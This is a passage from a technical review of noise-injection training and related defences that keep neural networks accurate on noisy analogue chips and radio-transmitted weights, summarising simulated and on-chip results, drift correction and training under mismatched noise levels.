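A transformer divides its input into pieces, such as patches of an image, and computes proportions, called attention, that set how much each piece draws on every other. Yao and colleagues found that noise changed the attention only slightly in the first eight of the network's twelve blocks, but increasingly in the last four. Their method, ABNAT, therefore trains the noisy student to reproduce the teacher's attention as well as its outputs.

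The simulated chip stores the eight bits of each weight separately, and each stored bit has a random error proportional to its value. The table gives averages over 30 draws, with the same noise in training and testing.

| Noise σ | Undefended | Noise injection | Noise injection and distillation | ABNAT |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 86.3% | 85.0% | 87.2% | 87.6% |
| 0.10 | 64.3% | 79.2% | 82.7% | 84.0% |
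| 0.15 | 10.1% | 71.5% | 75.0% | 78.7% |
| 0.20 | 2.1% | 58.9% | 62.5% | 70.1% |

Plain noise injection does worse than no defence at the lowest noise level, even though the training noise matches the deployment noise. At the highest level, it raises the accuracy of a nearly useless network to more than 50%.

The same methods largely failed on language models at σ = 0.20. Yao and colleagues measured perplexity, a model's uncertainty about the next piece of text. A perplexity of 1,000 is equivalent to guessing evenly among 1,000 possibilities, and a usable model is normally in the tens or lower. The 160-million-weight Pythia model had a perplexity of 7,682 after noise injection and 1,813 when it also learned to match the teacher's attention. For the 2.8-billion-weight version, attention matching and distillation together reduced perplexity from 2,330 to 941. None of these models is usable,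 but training used only about 262,000 pieces of text, repeated five times, so the short training may have contributed as much to the failure as the noise did.

### A simulated chip with many kinds of error

Rasch and colleagues simulated a phase-change chip with grids of 512 by 512 cells and 8-bit signal converters. They included programming noise, read noise, drift, noise on the outputs, a limited output range and voltage losses along the wires. Even before drift, the simulated errors together change the result of a typical multiplication by about 15%, roughly as much as rounding the weights or inputs to 4 bits.

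The 11 networks tested had between 0.3 million and 108 million weights. Six were convolutional networks (the usual kind of image classifier, which applies the same small filters across an image), three were recurrent networks for text and speech, and two were language transformers. Retraining took 1 to 5 epochs for RNN-T (a large speech recogniser), 80 for a Wide ResNet on CIFAR-100, and fewer than 12 for most ImageNet networks.

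The training noise did not exactly match the deployment noise. It included programming errors of the right form but no drift, and the researchers chose the strength that worked best over a simulated year of use. That strength was often about three times the nominal programming error, and five times for one text network.

To compare different tasks, Rasch and colleagues rescaled accuracy so that 100% means no loss from the chip and 0% means random guessing:

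normalised accuracy = 1 − (error on chip − clean error) / (error from guessing − clean error)

Their target was more than 99% one hour after programming. The table shows test errors, so lower is better except in the last column.

| Network and task | Clean error | Undefended, after 1 hour | Retrained, after 1 hour | Normalised accuracy after retraining |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-32, CIFAR-10 | 5.8% | 11.7% | 7.1% | 98.5% |
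| Wide ResNet-16, CIFAR-100 | 20.0% | 26.0% | 20.0% | 100.0% |
| ResNet-18, ImageNet | 30.5% | 47.9% | 32.2% | 97.5% |
| ResNet-50, ImageNet | 23.9% | 32.5% | 24.8% | 98.8% |
| DenseNet-121, ImageNet | 25.6% | 47.4% | 28.2% | 96.4% |
| Wide ResNet-50, ImageNet | 21.5% | 40.1% | 23.8% | 97.1% |
| Recurrent network, speech | 14.1% | 16.1% | 14.3% | 99.7% |
| Recurrent network, next word | 72.9% | 73.2% | 72.9% | 99.8% |
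| RNN-T, speech | 11.8% | 28.2% | 12.4% | 99.4% |

The two transformers, BERT and ALBERT, reached 99.8% and 97.8% on average over eight language tasks. Five of the 11 networks met the target: BERT, all three recurrent networks and one image classifier. The ImageNet networks all missed it, even though their first and last layers stayed digital. The target is fairly lenient, since RNN-T met it with about 5% more word errors than the original.

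Retraining on a simulated chip combines noise injection with several other changes. Rasch and colleagues separated some of their effects in ResNet-32. One hour after programming, the network's error was 11.9% without retraining, 8.0% after retraining with the chip's other imperfections but no noise, and 7.1% with the full method. About four fifths of this improvement came without noise injection, probably from fitting the weights and signal ranges to the chip. The noise helped more as the cells drifted. After a simulated year, the error was 8.4% with the full method and 11.4% when retraining left out the noise.

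Rasch and colleagues found that errors on inputs and outputs do the most harm. They increased one imperfection at a time until the typical multiplication error rose from 15% to 20%, then measured the accuracy of the retrained networks again. Output noise, coarse signal conversion and a curved converter response reduced accuracy the most. Convolutional networks were the most sensitive and recurrent networks the least. The ranking compares the harm done by equal amounts of error, so it doesn't show that output noise is the largest error on every chip. Voltage losses, for example, had to be almost 12 times their normal size to cause the same increase in error.

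Tolerance for extra weight noise also varied widely. ResNet-18 lost 1% of its normalised accuracy when the phase-change noise was 1.2 times the normal level, while the text network tolerated three times the normal level. The damage is sometimes concentrated in a few layers. Protecting layers that hold only 2% of ResNet-50's weights, or 7% of ResNet-18's, from this noise would be enough to reach the target. DenseNet-121 and Wide ResNet-50 would need more than 60% of their weights protected.

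The simulation simplifies a real chip by treating random errors as Gaussian and calculating voltage losses from average currents, which can underestimate those losses about fivefold. Rasch and colleagues say it does not replace detailed circuit simulation.

### Noise injection compared with training for rounding

Quantisation-aware training, which simulates rounding during training, is already common for low-precision digital chips. If it protected well enough against random noise, a separate defence might be unnecessary. Wang, Borras and colleagues (2025), in *On Hardening DNNs against Noisy Computations*, compared it with noise-injection training on CIFAR-10. They added Gaussian noise to the output of every layer instead of the weights, so their results concern weight noise only indirectly.

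They summarised robustness by the midpoint noise level, the noise at which accuracy has fallen halfway from its maximum to chance. For a network with a maximum accuracy of 87% on ten classes, the halfway accuracy is 48.5%. They trained the ordinary and quantised networks for 500 epochs.

| Network | Clean accuracy, ordinary training | Midpoint, ordinary training | Midpoint, best quantised network | Midpoint, noise injection |
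|---|---|---|---|---|
| VGG-11 | 87.7% | 0.154 | 0.230 | 2.957 |
| ResNet-18 | about 87% | 0.495 | 0.665 | 3.023 |

Noise injection did far better than quantisation in both networks. In LeNet-5, a much smaller network, noise injection raised the midpoint from 0.286 to 2.59, while quantisation could more than triple it but lowered clean accuracy by about five points. The gap was wider in the two deeper networks, where quantisation raised the midpoint by only 49% and 34%. In VGG-11 it also reduced clean accuracy to 78.3%. Combining quantisation with noise injection did not significantly improve robustness further, but quantised networks trained with noise were as robust as unquantised ones, so a designer can use lower-precision numbers without losing the protection.

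Quantisation helped only when the gap between permitted activation values was fixed in advance. When the gap adapted to each layer's activations, 8-bit VGG-11 had a midpoint of 0.024, far below the ordinary network's 0.154. A large fixed gap probably forces the network to produce larger activations, which noise of a fixed size disturbs less. Noise injection could also lead to larger activations, since the unquantised networks had no fixed output range. The nineteenfold gain in VGG-11 may therefore be much larger than a chip with a limited range would allow.

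The comparison also favours noise injection because Wang and colleagues matched its training noise to the test noise at every level, whereas they trained the quantised networks without noise and tested them at all levels. The ranking is convincing when the noise level is known, but each midpoint for noise injection comes from a series of networks trained for different levels, so it is not the tolerance of any single network.

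### The cost in clean accuracy

Training with noise lowered the clean accuracy of Jacobson and colleagues' ResNet-18 by less than one point at noise levels up to 0.05 and by about two points at 0.07. The loss could be much larger for ViT-Tiny. Yao and colleagues measured a clean accuracy of 69.6% after noise injection at σ = 0.20, while the undefended network scored 86.3% even under mild noise, so the loss was at least 16.7 points. Distillation raised clean accuracy to 72.5% and ABNAT raised it to 79.3%, so part of the loss comes from the training method and is avoidable.

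The smaller language networks lost little or no accuracy in Rasch and colleagues' simulations. One second after programming, with all the chip's errors included except long-term drift, BERT's average error was 17.4%, compared with 17.5% for the original network on a digital computer. The next-word network's error was 72.9% in both cases. Since these two networks did this well under noise, their accuracy without noise can hardly have fallen much. ALBERT's error rose from 19.5% to 20.5%, but the figures don't separate the effect of retraining from the remaining effect of the noise.

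Whether training with noise improves accuracy depends on how precise the hardware is. Jacobson and colleagues also simulated two real types of memory. On resistive memory, which has large errors, training with noise of 0.05 raised ResNet-18's accuracy from 65.6% to 74.0%. On a much more precise kind of flash memory, the network trained without noise kept its full 79.3% accuracy, and training with the same noise reduced it to 78.7%.

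## Measurements on physical analogue chips

Physical chips can have errors that simulations leave out. Joshi et al. (2020) noted that earlier work on noise injection had mostly used small, shallow networks and lacked tests on real hardware. They took a ResNet-32 that scored 93.87% on CIFAR-10 in software and retrained it with Gaussian noise at 3.8% of each layer's largest weight. This noise level came from one set of measurements on phase-change cells, where the typical error was 0.94 microsiemens on a 25-microsiemens scale. They then wrote the network's 361,722 weights to a prototype chip, using two cells per weight and without screening out defective cells.

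About 25 seconds after programming, the network scored 93.75%, almost the same as in software. The chip only stored the weights, and the researchers ran the network on a digital computer using the conductances they read back. The test therefore included programming noise, drift and defective cells, but not the errors that arise when a chip multiplies and converts signals.

The paper's main accuracy figures, 93.7% on CIFAR-10 and 71.6% on ImageNet, are simulated. Joshi and colleagues measured how much the conductance varied at 11 levels, with 10,000 cells per level, and added random errors of that size to the trained weights. The ImageNet network, ResNet-34, was too large for the chip. The comparison with other kinds of training is also simulated, and on ImageNet noise injection gave about 6 percentage points more accuracy than ordinary training or training with 4-bit weights. Only the noise-trained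 network was run on the chip, so the measured accuracy of 93.75% shows that such a network works on real cells, but not how much of that accuracy is due to the injected noise.

### Correcting for drift

Without correction, this network's accuracy fell to 10%, no better than guessing, within about 1,000 seconds. The average drift exponent was 0.06, so by then a typical cell had lost only about a fifth of its conductance since the first reading. But each layer passed a weakened signal to the next, and the loss built up through the network. Noise injection offers little protection against drift, because drift moves all the conductances in the same direction, while injected noise averages to zero.

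Joshi and colleagues used one number per crossbar to correct the part of the drift common to all cells. They applied a fixed voltage to some of the columns soon after programming, recorded the total current, and repeated the measurement later. If the current has fallen from 100 units to 80, the cells have kept 80% of their conductance on average, so dividing the crossbar's outputs by 0.8 restores them to their original scale. With this correction, accuracy stayed above 92.6% for a day.

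A single factor can't correct for cells that drift at different rates, so the second method, adaptive batch normalisation statistics update (AdaBS), adjusts each column separately. Batch normalisation, a standard part of ResNets, subtracts a stored mean from each channel's sums and divides by a stored standard deviation, both recorded during training. It then applies a learned scale and shift. AdaBS sends some training images through the chip, measures the mean and standard deviation again, and replaces the stored values. It doesn't change the weights or the learned scale and shift.

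Suppose a channel's sums had a mean of 2 and a standard deviation of 4 during training, so that a sum of 6 became (6 − 2)/4 = 1. After some drift, the mean is 1.6, the standard deviation is 3.2, and the same image produces a sum of 4.8. Using the old mean and standard deviation gives (4.8 − 2)/4 = 0.7, while using the new ones gives (4.8 − 1.6)/3.2 = 1, as before.

AdaBS kept accuracy above 93.5% for a day, 0.9 points better than the single factor. It needed 2,600 images, about 5% of the training set. Joshi and colleagues also built a model of the cells that reproduced the day's measurements. Under this model, the advantage would grow to 1.8 points after a year, and to 7 points for ResNet-34 on ImageNet.

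AdaBS requires no retraining, but it does require keeping the calibration images and periodically running them through the chip. It also relies on stored statistics, which most transformers don't have because they normalise each input separately.

### Chips that do the multiplication

The NeuRRAM chip performs multiplications inside its resistive memory, which has 3 million cells across 48 cores. Wan, Kubendran and colleagues (2022), in *A compute-in-memory chip based on resistive random-access memory*, found that most of the error in its weights appears within a second after programming, as the conductances drift. The drift had an average standard deviation of 2.8 microsiemens, on a scale of 40 microsiemens for image networks. Checking all the cells three times and rewriting those that had drifted reduced the standard deviation to about 2 microsiemens.

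Wan and colleagues trained ResNet-20, a classifier with about 274,000 weights, with Gaussian noise based on these measurements. In simulation, training with noise raised its accuracy on CIFAR-10 under noise from 25.3% to 86.0%. On the chip, the same network scored 83.7%. The simulation included the conductance shift and the limited precision of the signal converters, but left out other effects, such as voltage losses along the wires. The omitted effects probably account for most of the 2.3-point difference.

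They recovered most of that difference by tuning the network to the individual chip. They wrote the first layer to the chip, ran training images through it, and used the measured outputs to retrain the remaining layers in software. Then they wrote the second layer, and so on to the last. Each layer could learn to compensate for the actual errors of the layers before it, and no cell had to be rewritten. This raised accuracy by 2.0 points to 85.7%, compared with 87.0% for a software model with 4-bit weights.

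NeuRRAM's final result therefore depends on both noise injection and tuning on the chip. The tuned weights compensate for one chip's errors and may not suit another's, so a manufacturer would have to tune each chip separately, and again for every new network.

A 64-core phase-change chip from IBM came close to software accuracy without such tuning. In *A 64-core mixed-signal in-memory compute chip based on phase-change memory*, Le Gallo, Khaddam-Aljameh and colleagues (2022) calibrated the chip's signal converters once, independently of any network. They retrained ResNet-9 (1.87 million weights) for 200 epochs with weight clipping, output noise, simulated 8-bit converters and twice the expected programming noise. The network scored 92.8% on CIFAR-10 on the chip, compared with 93.7% in software. A noise-trained captioning network with 4.1 million weights, which used all 64 cores, matched its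 software version within normal variation.

For ResNet-9, a simulation with only weight errors and 8-bit rounding came very close to the measured accuracy. This is compatible with the gap that Wan and colleagues found, because the two chips have different circuits and the ResNet-9 simulation used weight errors measured on the chip's own cores. The simulation explains that chip's accuracy but doesn't show that Le Gallo and colleagues could have predicted it beforehand.

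Noise injection isn't always necessary for a usable result. *An analog-AI chip for energy-efficient speech recognition and transcription* (Ambrogio, Narayanan and colleagues, 2023) tested two networks on another IBM phase-change design. A small network that recognises spoken keywords, retrained with noise on its weights and activations, scored 86.1% on the chip against 86.8% in software. A version of the speech recogniser RNN-T with 45 million weights was spread over five chips without retraining. Its word error rate rose from 7.5% to 9.5%, and to 9.9% after a week without recalibration.

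That is a much smaller loss than the one Rasch and colleagues simulated for an unprotected RNN-T, although their network and chip model were different. Ambrogio and colleagues also protected the network in other ways. They first identified the most sensitive layers, and left one small layer on digital hardware. For two other layers, they stored every weight twice with opposite signs, which cancels fixed errors in the surrounding circuits. Spreading the most sensitive layer over more cells reduced the error rate further, to 9.3%. They did not retrain either network on the chip.

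Chen and colleagues (2025) measured the benefit of retraining most directly, in *Demonstration of transformer-based ALBERT model on a 14nm analog AI inference chip*. They wrote ALBERT's 7.1 million analogue weights to a single phase-change chip. ALBERT uses the same weights in all 12 layers, so every programming error affects the calculation 12 times. Averaged over seven language tasks, accuracy was 1.8% lower than in software. Hardware-aware fine-tuning contributed 4.4%, so without it the gap would have been about 6%.

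Drift reduced ALBERT's accuracy by about another 5% over 30 days, and recalibration cut that loss to less than 1%, so correcting for drift mattered about as much as retraining in this experiment.

### Training on noise recorded from chips

Researchers can record a chip's errors and inject those instead of assuming that the noise is Gaussian. Cherupally, Meng and colleagues (2021), in *Improving DNN Hardware Accuracy by In-Memory Computing Noise Injection*, did this with two chip designs based on SRAM, the fast digital memory found in ordinary processors. SRAM cells store their bits reliably, but errors arise when a column adds up 256 products as one analogue voltage and a converter rounds the result to one of 11 values. The injected noise is therefore on the sums rather than the weights.

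The researchers built a table from 409,600 measurements on the chips. For every correct sum, it gives the probability of each possible reading. During training, they replaced each sum with a random reading drawn from this table. They also tested the networks this way instead of on the chips, because the chips were too small to hold a whole network and running one piece by piece would have taken too long.

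Training with recorded noise helped much more when the chip was noisier. In the noisiest setting of the first design, it raised the CIFAR-10 accuracy of a VGG network with 1-bit weights from 68.3% to 86.4%. In the noisiest setting of the second design, it raised the accuracy of a 1-bit ResNet-18 from 67.4% to 83.6%, but in a quieter setting the same network gained only 3.8 points.

Cherupally and colleagues also recorded the noise of five copies of the first design and trained a separate ResNet-18 for each. A network trained on a chip's own noise did best with that chip's noise. A single network trained on the pooled noise of all five did only slightly worse and needed one training run instead of five. This suggests that copies of the same design share much of their noise. But they made this comparison at the design's quietest voltage, and five chips are too few to show how bad an unusual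 one might be. They also tested the pooled network on pooled noise, where it did at least as well as the individually trained networks, but no physical chip has that mixture of errors.

Training with recorded noise also gave better results than training with the Gaussian weight noise of Joshi and colleagues and of Zhou and colleagues at equivalent strength, especially on the noisier settings. The test noise came from the same recordings, which gave the new method an advantage. Still, the result shows that the shape of the noise matters as well as its strength.

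### Language models on a 16-chip cluster

Most language models are autoregressive, meaning they write one token (a word or part of a word) at a time and don't revise earlier ones. If weight noise makes such a model choose a wrong token, all the later tokens build on the mistake. A diffusion language model starts with a sequence of blanks and fills them in over many rounds, beginning with the tokens it predicts with the highest confidence.

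In *Beyond Autoregression*, Feng, Ye and colleagues (2026) compared the two kinds of model on a cluster of 16 flash-memory chips. The chips performed the multiplications in the attention and feed-forward layers, and digital hardware did the rest. The effective weight noise was about 15% of each weight's value. The researchers report no noise-injection training for these models, so the experiment tests how robust each way of generating text is by itself.

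| Model size | Quality lost on chips, autoregressive | Quality lost on chips, diffusion | Noise tolerated, autoregressive | Noise tolerated, diffusion |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 45 million weights | 1.1% | 0.8% | 0.19 | 0.27 |
| 125 million weights | 0.75% | 0.19% | 0.28 | 0.58 |
| 8 billion weights | 31.6% | 10.5% | 0.03 | 0.09 |

Quality is measured by loss on text for the two smaller sizes and by accuracy on GSM8K for the largest. The tolerated noise is the level at which quality has fallen by 2%, and the diffusion models tolerated 1.4 to 3 times as much noise. These thresholds range from 0.03 to 0.58, so they can't have come directly from runs at the chips' own noise level of 0.15. Feng and colleagues call them provisional. The measured differences in quality are firmer evidence.

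The small models are matched pairs, but the two 8-billion-weight models, Llama-3 and LLaDA, were trained and prompted differently. Llama-3 scored higher than LLaDA on digital hardware (74.8% against 70.2%) but lower on the chips (51.2% against 62.8%).

In simulation, Feng and colleagues found no consistent advantage in drawing new noise in every round of diffusion over keeping the same noise throughout. New noise should have helped if the explanation were that errors average out over the many rounds. The timing of the model's commitment to a token mattered more. When they forced a 45-million-weight diffusion model to commit to a token in round 8 instead of at the start, the rate of mismatches afterwards fell from 0.835 to 0.265.

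LLaDA lost 40% of its accuracy on the chips with 64 rounds and 4% with 512, but each answer took nearly eight times as much time and energy with 512 rounds.

### How far the chip evidence goes

Chip experiments reveal errors that simulations leave out, and they let researchers check the simulations' noise models. They provide much less evidence about how accuracy varies between chips, because the ResNet and ALBERT results each come from a single chip, and the five chips in the speech experiment held different parts of one network. Cherupally and colleagues compared copies of the same chip, but only using noise recorded from them.

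The networks are also small. Büchel and colleagues noted in 2025 that experiments on chips had confirmed the benefit of noise-injection training and related methods only for convolutional and recurrent networks with fewer than 50 million weights. The ALBERT results extend this to transformers, but not to larger models. The flash-memory cluster ran models with 8 billion weights, but those runs don't test the defence.

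It is also hard to separate the effect of noise injection from that of the other remedies used with it. In Joshi and colleagues' simulations at 3.8% noise, leaving out any one of weight clipping, the adjusted learning rate or the start from an already trained network lowered accuracy by at least a point. Even ALBERT's 4.4% is the effect of hardware-aware fine-tuning as a whole, and in Rasch and colleagues' simulation of ResNet-32, most of the initial gain came from parts of the retraining other than noise. None of these studies trained two networks that differed only in the injected noise and wrote both to several copies of the same chip, which would be necessary to isolate the effect on real hardware.

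## When the noise differs from the noise used in training

Noise levels can change after training, such as when a chip warms up, its cells age, or a car downloading a network drives behind a building. Because the best weights depend on the noise level, a network trained for one level loses some accuracy at others. Researchers disagree about how serious that loss is. Experiments with radio transmission suggest that training at one moderate noise level can work across a wide range of conditions. Another group concluded from simulations of analogue chips that training at a fixed level works only if engineers know the noise precisely.

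### AirNet: a network sent as a radio signal

AirNet, by Jankowski and colleagues, sends each weight as one radio symbol without an error-correcting code, so the weights arrive with noise. If the channel allows 1.2 million symbols in the available time, the network can have at most 1.2 million weights. The experiments simulate the channel in software.

The base station starts with a network that is too large for the channel. It prunes the filters or neurons with the smallest weights, retrains the rest to recover the lost accuracy, and repeats both steps until the network fits. It removes whole filters, so it doesn't have to send a detailed list of missing weights. During retraining, it injects noise of the strength expected at a chosen target SNR, and the pruned network also learns from the outputs of a large one (distillation).

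The noise has to be present during pruning. When Jankowski and colleagues pruned without noise and injected it only in a final round of retraining, accuracy was much lower at every SNR below 20 dB. They explain that a network trained with noise comes to rely on a few important filters in each layer, so pruning removes the less important ones. Pruning without noise selects different filters, and later retraining can't restore the lost robustness.

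The digital alternative is to prune, round and compress the weights, then send them with an error-correcting code. Jankowski and colleagues compared AirNet with two such methods, DeepCABAC and SuRP, and generously assumed that the code reaches the channel's theoretical capacity. At 5 dB, that capacity is about 2 bits per symbol, so 1.2 million symbols carry about 2.5 million bits, and the digital methods have to compress the network drastically. AirNet can use the same symbols to send 1.2 million weights, each with a small error.

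AirNet recovered the original accuracy of a small version of VGG16 on CIFAR-10 at 15 dB, while the digital methods were still well below it at 35 dB. On Tiny ImageNet, which has 200 classes of small photographs, AirNet needed 30 dB and about 4.5 million symbols to recover ResNet-34's original accuracy, and again did much better than the digital methods.

The results were less one-sided under fading, where the strength of the received signal varies between transmissions. At an average SNR of 5 dB, the digital methods tended to beat basic AirNet if the transmitter knew the state of the channel for each transmission and could adjust its rate.

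AirNet does better at low SNR if it prunes the network further and uses the spare symbols to protect weights from noise. The simplest way is to send a weight twice and average the two received values, which halves the noise variance. Jankowski and colleagues got better results over a wide range of SNRs by mapping each weight to a point on a spiral and sending the point's two coordinates. The receiver recovers the weight from the nearest point on the spiral. Winding the spiral more tightly improves precision on a good channel, but on a bad one the receiver can mistake a large positive weight for a negative one. On a 5 dB channel without fading, basic AirNet never recovered the small VGG16's original accuracy, but the version with spirals recovered it at about 8 million symbols.

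The base station gives this extra protection to the most sensitive layers first. It measures a layer's sensitivity by the largest eigenvalue of its Hessian, which is the loss's curvature in the most sharply curved direction. Training with noise at 5 dB greatly reduced this curvature in the layers of VGG16, as the theory of flat minima predicts. A simpler measure of sensitivity, the change in loss when noise is added to one layer at a time, gave priority to the later layers. At low SNR, allocating protection this way worked less well than protecting all layers equally, so the early layers seem to need more protection than this measure suggests.

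### Accuracy at the wrong noise level

To study mismatch, Jankowski and colleagues trained networks at SNRs between 0 and 10 dB, plus one without noise, then tested them all at SNRs between 0 and 35 dB. At each test SNR, the network trained for that SNR did best. Networks trained at a moderate SNR still did reasonably well over a wide range, and their accuracy declined gradually as the channel got worse. The network trained without noise did badly at low SNRs. ResNet-34 on Tiny ImageNet showed the same pattern.

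This gradual decline is an advantage over digital transmission, which usually fails abruptly. An error-correcting code designed for an SNR of 10 dB works at or above that level, but below it the receiver cannot decode the message. Analogue transmission has no such threshold, so a base station with only a rough estimate of the SNR can still deliver a usable network.

Joshi and colleagues found a similar tolerance for weight noise in their chip research. They trained ResNet-32 at several noise levels and tested each version at several levels, averaging over 10 training runs and 100 draws of test noise. Accuracy was generally highest when the two levels were about equal, though in most cases training with somewhat more noise than the test used gave equal or slightly higher accuracy, within about 0.1 points. Accuracy suffered when training noise exceeded 8% of a layer's largest weight, because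 training no longer reached the original accuracy in the same number of epochs. With errors measured on phase-change cells, a fairly broad range of training levels gave similar results, so engineers did not need to measure the noise very precisely.

Overestimating the noise can cause a much larger loss of accuracy in a transformer, as the low clean accuracy of ViT-Tiny after plain noise injection at σ = 0.20 showed. ABNAT, the attention-matching method of Yao and colleagues, reduces this loss. With training noise of 0.20 and test noise of only 0.01, it was 9.7 points more accurate than plain noise injection. It also helped when the training noise was too weak, and was up to 10.9 points more accurate after training at 0.15 and testing at 0.20.

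### One network for many channels

One remedy is to train a separate network for each noise level and choose between them at deployment. In AirNet, the right network also depends on the bandwidth, which is the number of symbols the channel allows. Ten SNRs and five bandwidths would require 50 networks for a single task, and a base station may serve many tasks. Jankowski and colleagues consider this impractical and test two alternatives.

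The first option is to train a single network over a range of SNRs. Training cycles through the lowest SNR in the range, the highest, and a random one in between. The resulting network works over a wide range but performs worse than separate networks. Training from −3 to 30 dB greatly reduced accuracy at the lowest SNRs. Training from −3 to 10 dB worked better there, but accuracy on good channels levelled off at a lower value.

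The second alternative stores two boundary networks, w_min for the lowest SNR and w_max for the highest. For any SNR in between, the base station sends a weighted average of the two:

w = α · w_min + (1 − α) · w_max

α = (SNR_max − SNR) / (SNR_max − SNR_min)

Suppose the range is 0 to 20 dB and the channel is at 5 dB. Then α is 15/20 = 0.75. If a weight is 0.40 in w_min and 0.80 in w_max, the base station sends 0.75 × 0.40 + 0.25 × 0.80 = 0.50.

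Averaging the weights of two good networks often gives a bad network. In the two-weight network used earlier, (4, 1) and (1, 4) both give the correct output of 4, but their average, (2.5, 2.5), gives 6.25. Jankowski and colleagues avoid this by training the averages as well. Both boundary networks start from the same weights. One training step improves w_min at the lowest SNR and the next improves w_max at the highest. A third step trains the average for a randomly chosen SNR, using the noise at that SNR.

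Interpolation outperformed the separate networks at all SNRs, most clearly at low ones. Curved functions for α worked about as well as the straight line. With five bandwidths, the base station would store 10 networks instead of 50. However, it has to know the SNR before transmission to choose α, which isn't necessary with a single network trained over the whole range.

Interpolation fails outside the range used in training. Boundary networks trained for 0 to 20 dB lost accuracy sharply at −3 dB. At that SNR the formula gives α = 23/20 = 1.15, so w_max would have a coefficient of −0.15, a combination that never occurred during training. Widening the range seems to do little harm, however. Jankowski and colleagues found that the gain did not depend on the exact range, provided that it included the SNRs met in use. This is an advantage over the single network, which did worse at low SNR when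 they widened its range.

### Training with noise of random strength

Interpolation suits a base station that prepares a new transmission for each user. But a chip already holds its weights, and rewriting them whenever the temperature changes would be slow and add new programming errors. The same weights therefore have to work at every noise level the chip encounters.

Wang, Borras and colleagues (2025), in *Variance-Aware Noisy Training*, address this by making the strength of the injected noise random:

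σ_var ~ N(α · σ_train, θ)

x ~ N(0, σ_var)

Here N(m, s) is a Gaussian distribution with mean m and standard deviation s, σ_train is the noise level measured on the hardware, and x is the noise that training adds to one activation. The parameter θ controls how much the noise strength varies, and α, which is unrelated to the α in AirNet, shifts its average. Training draws a new strength for every image and new noise for every activation, which adds no significant computation.

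For hardware noise of 0.5, Wang and colleagues used α = 0.45 and θ = 0.25. The training noise strengths then centre on 0.225. About one training image in seven gets more noise than the hardware produces, and a few get much more.

The noise is on the activations passed between layers, not on the weights. Klein, a co-author of the method, says the group made this choice in related experiments because a signal passed between layers has already accumulated errors from both reading the weights and multiplying by them.

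To measure robustness, Wang and colleagues tested each network at noise levels from 0.1 to 3.0, a range based on earlier measurements of analogue hardware. They also trained a separate network for each level and joined the results into a curve, which they treat as the upper limit for any method. The robustness score is the area under a network's accuracy curve divided by the area under this upper curve:

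rAUC = ∫ A(σ) dσ / ∫ A_ideal(σ) dσ

A score of 100% means that one network does as well overall as a set of separately trained ones. They also compared accuracy at σ_train with that of ordinary fixed-level training. The θ that gave the highest robustness score without reducing this accuracy was roughly 0.4 times σ_train. The table shows selected results for ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10.

| σ_train | θ | Robustness score, fixed strength | Robustness score, random strength | Change in accuracy at σ_train, in points |
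|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.05 | 37.9% | 43.2% | +0.2 |
| 0.3 | 0.05 | 48.1% | 51.8% | +0.2 |
| 0.5 | 0.25 | 58.6% | 86.5% | 0 |
| 0.9 | 0.35 | 71.0% | 94.1% | +0.9 |
| 1.5 | 0.65 | 82.0% | 97.5% | 0 |
| 1.9 | 0.75 | 84.7% | 97.1% | +0.3 |
| 2.1 | 0.85 | 83.7% | 97.0% | +1.0 |

At 0.5, randomizing the noise strength during training raises the score from 58.6% to 86.5% without reducing accuracy at the expected noise level. The gains at 0.1 and 0.3 are only about 5 and 4 points. Keeping accuracy high under weak noise required a small θ, so training included hardly any strong noise. Wang and colleagues also suspect that they chose a poor θ for 0.3.

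They then used the settings found on CIFAR-10, without further tuning, for ResNet-18 and ResNet-50 on two harder image datasets. The robustness score improved in every case. On Tiny ImageNet, it rose from 38.5% to 89.9% under noise that they consider typical of analogue hardware. Accuracy at σ_train mostly held up, but it fell in all these experiments when σ_train was 0.3.

### Why the two groups disagree about fixed-level training

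Wang and colleagues conclude that fixed-level training is "only effective when the noise characteristics are precisely known", and Klein writes that accuracy "collapses rapidly" when the training and test noise levels differ. But Jankowski and colleagues report that accuracy declines gradually, and that training at a moderate SNR gives reasonable accuracy over a wide range of channels. Both sides measured curves of similar shape, with the best accuracy when the test noise matched the training noise. Much of the disagreement comes from how far, and in which direction, they moved the test noise away from the training noise.

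An AirNet network trained at 5 dB was tested from 0 to 35 dB. The noise has 1.8 times the training standard deviation at 0 dB and about one thirtieth of it at 35 dB, so almost all of the mismatch is towards weaker noise. By contrast, Wang and colleagues trained a network at σ = 0.5 and tested it with noise up to six times as strong, with 86% of the test range above the training level. The AirNet experiments hardly tested noise stronger than that used in training.

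The scale also matters. Jankowski and colleagues plot accuracy against noise in decibels, so every doubling of the noise takes up the same space on the axis. The robustness score gives equal weight to equal steps in the noise's standard deviation, σ, so strong noise dominates it. If they had plotted accuracy against σ, the range from 0 to 6 dB would have filled about half the axis.

A network can also have a low robustness score and still be suitable for a particular chip. The network trained at 0.1 scored 37.9% because it did poorly over a range that extends to 30 times its training noise. If a chip's noise only varies between 0.08 and 0.12, that score is of little use for predicting how well the network will work on it.

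Where the noise is added probably explains some of the remaining difference. AirNet transmits its weights at fixed power, so making them all larger gives no protection. Wang and colleagues add noise of a fixed size to the activations, so larger activations can reduce its relative effect. Klein observed that networks trained with additive activation noise did increase their weights. Training at a noise level of 0.5 encourages activations large enough to withstand that level, but there is little benefit in making them larger still. Occasional stronger noise would encourage larger activations, which help at every noise level.

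This could explain why one network came within about 3% of the upper limit in the chip simulations, while AirNet's single network performed worse than separate networks. It is unlikely to be the whole explanation, because ResNet-18 uses batch normalisation, which Klein found to suppress this kind of growth.

Noise injected in one place can still protect against errors in another. Joshi and colleagues injected noise into the input images, the inputs of each layer or the sums inside each layer, and also tried weight noise proportional to each weight. All four methods reached similar accuracy on CIFAR-10 under simulated errors from phase-change memory, but only after the strength of the noise was tuned. With their own method, the researchers could set the strength directly from a measurement of the memory cells, and accuracy also held up better over time.

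A ResNet-18 trained at a fixed noise level of 1.9 reached 84.7% of the upper limit over the whole range from 0.1 to 3.0, so the claim, based on these results, that fixed-level training needs precise knowledge of the noise is too strong. They do show that underestimating the noise can greatly reduce performance. For convolutional networks, a moderately high estimate seems safer than a low one, which fits the findings of Joshi and colleagues, and of Jacobson and colleagues, who got slightly better results with training noise a little above the test level. The ViT-Tiny results show that a much too high estimate can do the same damage as a low one.

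If the noise is likely to vary widely, training with noise of random strength looks like a better default than training at a fixed level, since it has almost no downside. The evidence is weaker for weight noise, which Wang and colleagues did not test. AirNet's single network, trained over a range of SNRs, was less accurate than separate networks.

### When the kind of error changes

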